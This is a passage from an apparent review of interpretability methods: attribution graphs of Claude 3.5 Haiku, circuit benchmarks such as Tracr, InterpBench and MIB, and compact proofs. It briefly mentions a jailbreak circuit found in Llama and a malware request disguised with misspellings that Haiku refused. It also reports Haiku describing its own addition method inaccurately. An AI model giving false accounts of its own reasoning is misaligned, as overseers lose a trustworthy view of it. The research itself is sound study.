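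In that case, the large correction would at least be a warning. But for a flagged applicant with both a and b true, the surrogate and the network both give 0.5, so the correction is zero. The graph attributes the approval entirely to a, although the network approved the loan because of b. To discover this, the researcher would have to change a and run the original network again.

In an attribution graph, the corrections appear as error nodes. They influence later features but have no inputs, and nobody can say what they represent.

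Freezing the attention patterns makes it possible to calculate the remaining effects exactly. An attention head determines both where to take information from and what to copy. Once the first of these is fixed, copying is a linear operation. With the normalisation values also fixed, the direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w adds up all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. If s has an activation of 4 and w is 0.5, s contributes 2. Adding up the contributions from all earlier features, tokens and error nodes gives the total input to t, which becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. These sums are exact for the local replacement model, but they describe the original network only as well as the transcoder does.

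### Pruning and labelling

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the team keeps only the most influential parts. To measure influence, they drop the minus signs from the connection weights, scale the weights going into each node to add up to 1, multiply the weights along each path to the output and add up the results.

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from a token in the prompt and 25% from another error node. The token's influence is 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. The two error nodes together have an influence of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.55.

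Ameisen and colleagues define the replacement score as the share of influence on the output that begins at the prompt's tokens. In one example from the research model, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, so the other 39% of the influence began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 63% began at error nodes. A more lenient measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit when features explain most of the input to an important node. The same two graphs had completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively.

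Pruning adds to what the graph leaves unexplained. The table shows the effect on a graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Every discarded node counts as an error in the completeness score here.

| Share of influence kept when choosing nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Dropping the minus signs also means that two strong effects can look influential even if they cancel each other out.

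The researchers then label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, and group similar features into "supernodes". On another acronym prompt, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The team treated the three as one because only the fact that "Digital" starts with D mattered for the graph. The right grouping depends on what the researcher wants to explain, and the team found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed.

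The labels can be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so labeling any single feature "say 'during'" would exaggerate its range. They also mistook a feature that detects the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that detects a sum ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came next in the sample texts.

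Others have since automated the labelling. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and had it sort them into supernodes. On automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, grouped features by what influences them and what they influence, then used language models to write and score a description of each group. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found groups responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) and could change the model's behaviour by steering them. These methods save a lot of work, but a well-labelled graph can still describe a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

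### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin from a similar sentence.

In the attribution graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital. The two paths met at features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model takes the two steps, although it also uses a shortcut.

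The team then tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the group labelled "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" directly stopped the model from answering with a capital.

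Suppressing a group of features might change the answer simply by damaging the computation, so the researchers tried to produce a specific wrong answer. They replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and identified the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

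This is strong evidence that the answer can depend on a representation of the state, but it doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on that representation instead of the shortcut. The team also had to use unnaturally strong interventions. To suppress a feature, they usually set it to a negative multiple of its original activation, because setting it to zero often changed too little. Some swaps with places that are not American states needed even larger changes, which suggests that those features fit less naturally into the same pathway.

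The intermediate step also appears on other prompts. Patel and colleagues' automated method found a group of features for it in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also reports that the circuits for this kind of reasoning in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 look similar to those in Claude.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition of small numbers is easier to study because researchers can test every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active, so for these sums they didn't have to guess a feature's role from a sample of texts.

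For 36 + 59, the graph contained several parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, using features for "about 36" and "about 60" to activate a feature for "about 92". Another determined the last digit, using a "lookup" feature that detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and activated features for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths produced 95.

The lookup features exist because no feature can detect a sum in a single step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers x and y directly receives an input of the form p(x) + q(y), so

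[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Suppose a feature is active exactly when this input is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one of the brackets on the right must be positive too. The feature will then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide.

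Interventions showed that the two kinds of path were largely separate. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

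The same lookup feature is active in texts that don't look like sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for Haiku's answer to the sum in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum. Some computed an approximate total and others computed the last digit in parallel, with no sign of carrying.

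Haiku's account was partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But the tens depend on the carried 1 in the school method, while Haiku's estimate of the total survived when the researchers disrupted the last digit. This experiment is important evidence because the graph alone could have missed a carrying step hidden in its error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

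### What the interventions can confirm

Some of these interventions are weaker tests than they seem. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the attention patterns fixed and set the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers to values calculated in advance. A direct effect of one feature on another is then almost certain to appear, because it depends on the same weights the researchers used to draw the connection.

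If the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, then suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically. Whether C also weakens and the word becomes less likely depends on the original network, so these later effects are the real test of the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

In most of the case studies, the team changed whole groups of features across the range of layers where this had the largest effect, then checked whether the other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. These checks are much less precise than a graph, which also shows how strongly each feature affects every other.

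Ameisen and colleagues tested these claims more systematically. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared each feature's predicted influence on later features with the actual change. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be large.

They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original 18-layer model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Both measures worsened over the following layers, and the changes diverged much more in size than in direction.

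The largest transcoders were slightly less faithful on this test, even though they reconstructed the network's activations more accurately. Reconstruction error is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a transcoder works like the original network. Separate transcoders for each layer gave broadly similar results, although their errors accumulated slightly faster.

### Prompts the method can't explain

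Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Even for these, the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

One common reason attribution graphs fail is that the interesting part of the computation is in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". Haiku correctly continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". The method Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 could have found this step, because it traced what made each head attend to a particular word.

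The omission is more serious when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified B as the right option. The team had to find three features by hand that seem to mark the correct option, and they still don't fully understand how attention uses them.

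Explaining attention in the same way is difficult because a head compares two positions in the text. If 200 features are active at each position, 40,000 pairs of features could contribute to the comparison. Several heads may also perform one function together, so studying one head at a time could be misleading.

Later methods for other kinds of models keep the same compromises. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, still freezes attention separately for each prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process both images and text, using a separate transcoder for each layer and error nodes for what the transcoders miss.

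Error nodes can also hide almost everything of interest. In one example, the writer used misspellings and random capital letters to disguise a request for malicious software, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Auditors would often want to study similarly unusual prompts.

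The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity is the explanation. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher must know that these features would otherwise have been active. The team found these features by comparing his name with an invented one, Michael Batkin, a comparison that a graph for a single prompt would not have suggested.

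### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write most of the line before selecting a rhyming word.

These features influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped promote the word "like", and suppressing them led the model to prepare for "habit" instead. The researchers also suppressed both planned words and activated a feature for "green" at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

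They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", but the rest of the line leads naturally to it.

This is good evidence that Haiku can plan a line around its last word, but not of how often it does so. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, either the model did not plan ahead or the transcoder lacked the necessary features.

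Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revisited the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, using a natural language autoencoder instead of a transcoder. The autoencoder's explanation of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then used this edit to steer the model, as they had in the experiment with odd and even numbers. With enough steering, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

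The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, including one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fully replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but in Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when done at the layer that Lindsey and colleagues had identified. The Haiku result supports the original finding with a method that doesn't depend on transcoder features. The evidence for Opus 4.6 is weaker, perhaps because the plan is in a different layer or spread over several tokens.

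### Do smaller models plan?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. They set two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to write text that prepares for it (backward planning). A model that represents "Austin" after reading "The capital of Texas" and then writes "is Austin" meets only the first condition, because it would have written "is" anyway.

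The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required "an", while the two smallest models always chose "a". In the larger model's graphs, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an".

Ablating the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. These effects were much weaker when the researchers prevented other features from responding. The "accountant" features therefore promoted "an" partly through later features, as the graph had indicated. A simple intervention can't confirm this kind of indirect effect.

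For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 first lines. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Its graphs suggested that, unlike Haiku, it began the second line with little planning. Features for a rhyming sound, such as "-ayed", were active at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features made the model attend back to that position and retrieve the sound. The researchers had to test this attention step separately because the graphs can't show it.

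To test for planning, researchers suppressed the original sound at the end of the first line and added features for a different one. The largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The researchers then removed the last word from each new line and had the steered model complete it. The model found the new rhyme no more often than when it completed the original line. If it had written the new line to prepare for the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more often.

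These results don't contradict the findings for Haiku, because the models differ and Hanna and Ameisen steered with sounds, whereas Lindsey and colleagues used whole words. A line may need little preparation to end in an "-ayed" word, since there are many to choose from, whereas "rabbit" makes sense in fewer contexts.

Hanna and Ameisen found a few features for specific upcoming words in couplets written by the larger models. When they activated these features during ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "in the night", and the larger models did so more often. But such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on how strongly they were activated.

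## Tests on networks whose workings are known

Suppressing a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku can show that an attribution graph is wrong, but nobody has a correct account of Haiku to compare the graph with. Some researchers have therefore built networks and functions whose workings they know in advance, so they can check whether an explanation is correct.

### Transformers compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation on one position at a time, such as checking whether a token is "x", becomes an MLP layer, and an operation that combines information from several positions becomes an attention head.

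One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers at the four positions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler lists the program's operations, works out every value each can take, converts each operation into neurons or an attention head, and assigns these parts to layers. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. In the compiled transformer, an MLP layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and the next attention head averages those numbers. The transformer also contains an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing. A correct circuit includes the MLP layer and attention head that compute the fraction, and excludes the two idle layers.

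Lindner and colleagues did not test any explanation methods, but Conmy and colleagues used Tracr to evaluate ACDC, their algorithm for finding circuits. On a small number of tasks, some of which used compiled networks, ACDC did about as well as subnetwork probing, which learns to remove as many parts of a network as possible while preserving its output.

Unlike trained transformers, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and no superposition. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression of the residual stream. The "x" program then needed only six numbers per position instead of 14. When they compressed a program that sorts numbers, the resulting transformer was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It stored each token's destination as a single number, whereas the compiled transformer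 had a separate direction for every possible destination. The original program therefore no longer described exactly how the compressed transformer worked, even though training had rewarded the compressed version for matching every layer.

### Transformers trained to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found a way to train more realistic networks whose workings are still known. Of their 86 small transformers, 85 implement programs compiled with Tracr, and one implements a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

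To build one, the researchers assign each part of the compiled program to a part of a new transformer, leaving some of the new attention heads spare. They then train the transformer to meet three conditions:

- It gives the right output on ordinary inputs.
- If the researchers replace an assigned part's activation with its value from another input, the output changes as it would in the program.
- If they do the same to a spare part, the output stays the same.

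An earlier training method lacked the third condition, and the spare parts of its networks often affected the output. The researchers trained their 16 main networks until each met the second and third conditions on every validation example.

They then compared ACDC with four other methods on these 16 networks. Each method ranked the connections, and its score was the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranked above one from outside it. For each of the other methods, the table shows how often ACDC's score on one randomly chosen network would be higher than that method's score on another.

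| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, whole components | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.541 | 0.028 |

On the InterpBench networks, ACDC was clearly better than edge attribution patching, although Syed and colleagues had found the reverse when they judged the methods against circuits found by hand. One of the two standards must be misleading, and it could be InterpBench. The slopes that edge attribution patching uses for its estimates were very small in these networks, possibly because of the unusually strict training, so the method may have failed because of how the researchers built the test. ACDC's advantage over subnetwork probing on connections was statistically significant but negligible in size.

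Because the true circuits are known, these networks can also be used to test the usual way of scoring a circuit. Gupta and colleagues ablated everything outside the true circuit in each network by replacing activations with their averages. Accuracy should have stayed near 100%, but it fell below 90% in nine of the 16 networks. In the network that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, accuracy was 0% when answers off by 0.05 or more counted as wrong, and 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction. A researcher scoring the correct circuit for this network this way would have had good reason to reject it.

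Ablating the spare parts one at a time had changed at most 9% of this network's answers, so the damage came from ablating them together. Gupta and colleagues think ablating many parts at once can push a network into states that never occur in normal use. The spare parts might also have acted as backups for each other, because the original training replaced only one at a time. To discourage such backups, the researchers replaced about half of the spare parts at once when they trained 69 further networks.

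### Functions with known descriptions

Testing a written summary requires a correct description to compare it with. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains over 2,000 generated functions with known descriptions: 1,000 functions of numbers, 1,000 that alter text (for example, by reversing a word), and smaller groups that respond to a concept or look up a fact. Some have an exception, such as a function that returns a country's capital except for countries in Asia.

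A language model chooses inputs, receives the outputs and writes a description of the function. For functions on numbers and text, it also writes code, which the researchers run and compare with the real function. To score the written descriptions, they have another language model use each one to pick the function's real behaviour from three examples. Guessing would score about 0.33.

| Function | Marked by | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 70B |
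|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Running the code | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Text | Running the code | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Text | Multiple choice | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Concepts | Multiple choice | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Facts | Multiple choice | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that even the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. GPT-4 tended to start with common words such as "apple" or "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. When the researchers gave it ten starting words, two of them relevant, its score rose to 0.89 for concepts and 0.92 for facts. These are all 2023 models, so current ones would probably do better.

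The scores depend heavily on how the researchers mark the answers. GPT-4's descriptions of the text functions scored 0.82 by multiple choice but 0.23 when the researchers ran its code. The two wrong options in the multiple-choice test came from other functions, so a vague description was often enough to rule them out. For a fact function with an exception, two of the ten questions concerned the exception, so a description that left it out could still score 0.8. The flagged loan applicant example has the same problem, but here the researchers made sure that the test included the exception.

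Running code can also be too lenient. One function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 tested it at every whole number between −50 and 50, then wrote code in which the fall takes place between −6 and 0. The researchers accept code if

average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)²

is below 0.1 for x between −128 and 128, where f is the real function and g is the code. Here the result works out at about 0.04, because the code is wrong over only a small part of that range. It passes with its most informative detail in the wrong place.

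### Do the results carry over?

The InterpBench networks resemble ordinary trained ones more than Tracr's do. For one task, Gupta and colleagues measured how far the distribution of each type's weights was from that of an ordinary network, with 0 meaning identical. The InterpBench network scored 0.16 and the Tracr network 6.87, though similar weights don't guarantee similar mechanisms.

The InterpBench network for choosing a name still differs greatly from GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues replaced the activation of one component at a time with its value from another sentence. For a typical circuit component, this changed 99% of the answers in the InterpBench network but only 1.4% in GPT-2, where they tested the circuit described by Wang and colleagues. Some GPT-2 components outside that circuit had larger effects than some inside it. GPT-2 seems to spread the task over many redundant parts,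 which makes its circuit much harder to find.

Each InterpBench network also performs only one task, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating tests on compiled transformers as a minimum standard, not as proof that a method works. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their networks won't give faithful results on large ones. This claim is too strong, because the small slopes may have put edge attribution patching at a disadvantage it wouldn't have elsewhere. A failure on a known network is a good reason to find out what went wrong before relying on the method.

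### Ranking methods without a known answer

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on ordinary language models instead. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and tasks that include choosing a name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Every method has to use the same altered prompts, which removes one source of the disagreements that Miller and colleagues found.

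For circuits, the researchers don't score a single circuit. They have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculate the circuit faithfulness score f for each. The main measure is the distance between the circuits and the model, averaged over all sizes k:

∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 is best. A second measure averages f itself and rewards circuits that perform well, even if they outperform the model. One method averaged 3.20 on the name task in Gemma 2, so its circuits preferred the right name much more strongly than the model did. That may help someone looking for the parts that promote a correct answer, but such a circuit is a poor account of the model's behaviour.

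Mueller and colleagues also included a small network with a known circuit for choosing a name, which let them score the ranking of connections as InterpBench does. The two columns below are therefore comparable.

| Method | Distance on GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Ranking on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.02 | 0.28 |
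| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Comparing outputs with later inputs | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Exact patching came closest to GPT-2's behaviour, but it ranked the known connections worse than chance. The last method, which makes no interventions, did badly on GPT-2 but about as well as most others on the known circuit. The two columns concern different networks, and the researchers used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They do show that even a nearly perfect match to a model's behaviour is weak evidence that a method can find the true connections.

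The distance also depends little on how well a method does with small circuits, the ones a person could read, because only a hundredth of the range of k lies below 1% of the connections. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 1% and matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards, its distance with the benchmark's ten sizes would be about 0.014, better than any in the table. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 320 connections, far more than the 68 in the circuit that Conmy and colleagues found for completing years.

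The benchmark is still useful for comparing methods under equal conditions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight new methods for finding circuits. Combining several methods improved the second measure, and discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples gave some of the best distances. On the name task in GPT-2 small, however, the distances ranged only from 0.02 to 0.03, which makes good methods hard to tell apart. The results include no score on the known circuit for any of the new methods.

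A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a model contains a particular variable. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1. If researchers set the part that holds the carry to its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such replacements that produce the predicted output.

No method found convincing evidence of a carry variable. The results for Gemma 2 were no better than chance, and the best result for Llama was 65%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, which would fit the evidence that Haiku adds without carrying. But the methods might have missed one stored in an unusual form, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

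For other variables, distributed alignment search worked best. It trains directions in the activations to behave like the proposed variable. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. In Gemma 2, for example, the average scores for the position of the correct option in a science question were 76% for distributed alignment search, 63% for neurons and 54% for sparse features. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it learns its directions from the hypothesis. Researchers can therefore use it to test a hypothesis they already have, but not to find a new one.

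### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also apply a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the explanation looks just as good as the one for the trained network, it must depend on something other than what the network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, popularized a control that tests whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. For a function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the simplest saliency explanation is the pair of weights, so changing the weights changes the explanation. The team tested whether this also holds for deep networks by replacing trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or progressively through the network. They also trained a network on shuffled labels. *Gradient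 based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as two methods that proved insensitive to what the network had learned.

Whether a saliency method fails this test can depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, any method that highlights the object will produce similar maps for trained and random networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones.

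Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the control to sparse autoencoders by training them on transformers with random weights. They concluded in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that automated scores could not distinguish these transformers from trained ones. This control changes the network itself, unlike Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks for neuron descriptions, which changed the labels.

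A single neuron shows how a random network can get a good score. Suppose someone picks weights for the loan form at random and happens to get

h = max(0, 0.9a − 0.1b − 0.1c)

This neuron is on exactly when a is true, so the description "a is true" would score almost perfectly. The description is correct, but the network has learned nothing about loans. Random networks still pass on information about their inputs, and text contains many recognisable patterns that a feature can respond to.

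If a method fails the control, a high score is therefore not evidence that training put the feature there or that the network uses it, although the descriptions may still be true. Researchers would need to show how much better the trained network does than a random one. Passing shows only that the result depends on what the network learned, and the method could still highlight the wrong part of every image.

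### Many explanations for the same network

Even when a network is fully known, there may be no single correct explanation to check a method's answer against. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux, Portet and colleagues, examines networks that compute simple functions of true-or-false inputs and are so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Besides the 3,209 valid circuits mentioned in the first section, the researchers found that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several fit, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the activations.

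The loan network has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. Its last step could be described as "approve if at least one neuron is on" or "approve if exactly one neuron is on". The two rules agree on every application because h₁ and h₂ are never on together. A researcher can distinguish them by forcing both neurons on. The score is then 1.5 and the network approves, which rules out "exactly one". But the network never enters this state by itself, so someone interested only in real applications could reasonably say that both descriptions are right.

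Some of the multiplicity may therefore be harmless. Makou and colleagues found circuits that were largely interchangeable, which suggests that counting circuits can exaggerate the number of mechanisms. Engineers may not need a unique explanation if the one they have correctly predicts what the network will do and what will happen when they change it. This argument is weaker when the explanations disagree about something important, such as whether a model intended to deceive. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests, which would at least reduce the number of candidates.

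These results also come from tiny networks with very few possible inputs. A language model's varied inputs would rule out many more explanations, but its many components also allow more possible explanations, so it's hard to predict whether the problem gets better or worse in larger networks.

### Training networks that are easier to check

When an ordinary network has too many connections to check, researchers can train one with fewer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so each remaining part connects to only a few others. The loan network is sparse in this sense, because h₁ does not depend on b and h₂ does not depend on a.

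The team compared sparse and ordinary transformers that predicted text about equally well. On average across a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuit that could do the task had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections in the sparse transformers as in the ordinary ones. Ablating only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

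*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary transformers.

These findings cover only the sparse transformers. To connect them to the models people already use, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. The training requires good predictions from any mixture of sparse and ordinary layers. This is stricter than matching outputs, but the sparse model is still a surrogate. Friedman and colleagues' experiments with brackets are a reason to test it on unfamiliar data before treating its circuits as the original model's.

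### Proving that an explanation is good enough

An explanation can also help prove how accurate a network is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this approach, called compact proofs. Researchers write a program, the verifier, that uses the network's weights and an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A better explanation lets the verifier check fewer cases and guarantee a higher accuracy.

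Suppose the lender's form has 50 yes-or-no entries, but the network still uses only a, b and c. There are several ways to prove that it follows the lender's rule.

| What the proof uses | Cases to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every possible application | 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion | 100% |
| The other 47 entries have zero weight | 8 | 100% |
| Also, b has no effect without the flag; skip flagged cases | 2 | 98% |

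The first explanation makes the proof far shorter without loosening the guarantee. The last proof is even shorter, but it has to assume that the network is wrong about every flagged applicant, so its guarantee is looser. A bad explanation can make a guarantee too low to be useful, but it can't make it false, because the verifier checks everything it uses against the weights. A proof also doesn't have to spell out every decision, unlike the exact trees extracted from small networks.

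In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used explanations of how transformers pick the largest of several numbers to prove guarantees about the transformers' performance. The proofs were shorter when they used more of the researchers' understanding of the network, and the guarantees were tight enough to measure how faithful each explanation was.

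The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. Suppose the loan network had 100 stray weights, each able to move the score by up to 0.01. If their effects were random, they would mostly cancel out and together move the score by about 0.1, too little to change a decision. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push the same way and move the score by 1. Since the score is normally only 0.5 from the approval cutoff, the proof could no longer guarantee any decision, even though the network would almost always be right.

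Large networks have far more of these small effects, and the effects pass through many layers. Gross and colleagues' transformers had one layer of attention and no MLP layers, yet the researchers still couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about what the attention heads copy. They suggest giving up the worst-case guarantee and estimating what typically happens, which might work on larger networks but would no longer be a proof.

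## Whether explanations help people and auditing agents

A correct explanation can still be useless to the person reading it, like the 12,802 exact rules for the income network. Some researchers therefore test explanations by seeing what people or AI agents can do with them.

### Predicting what the network will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a network's output on a new input. Researchers measure how much the predictions improve when people have an explanation. They have to withhold anything that reveals the output, because someone who reads "approved because a is true" can repeat the decision without understanding the network.

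Suppose people have to predict the loan network's decisions. If they know only that it approves half of all applications, they will be right 50% of the time. With the summary "approves when a", they will be right 99% of the time overall. For flagged applicants, they will still be right only half the time, but the summary will have made them confident in their predictions.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early controlled study of simulatability with five kinds of explanation, including LIME. In one test, participants predicted a model's outputs after studying examples without explanations, and again after studying them with explanations. In another, they saw the model's output for one input and predicted its output for an altered version. LIME improved predictions on tabular data, and a method that compared each input with similar cases improved predictions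 in the second test. There was little clear evidence of any other improvement. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped.

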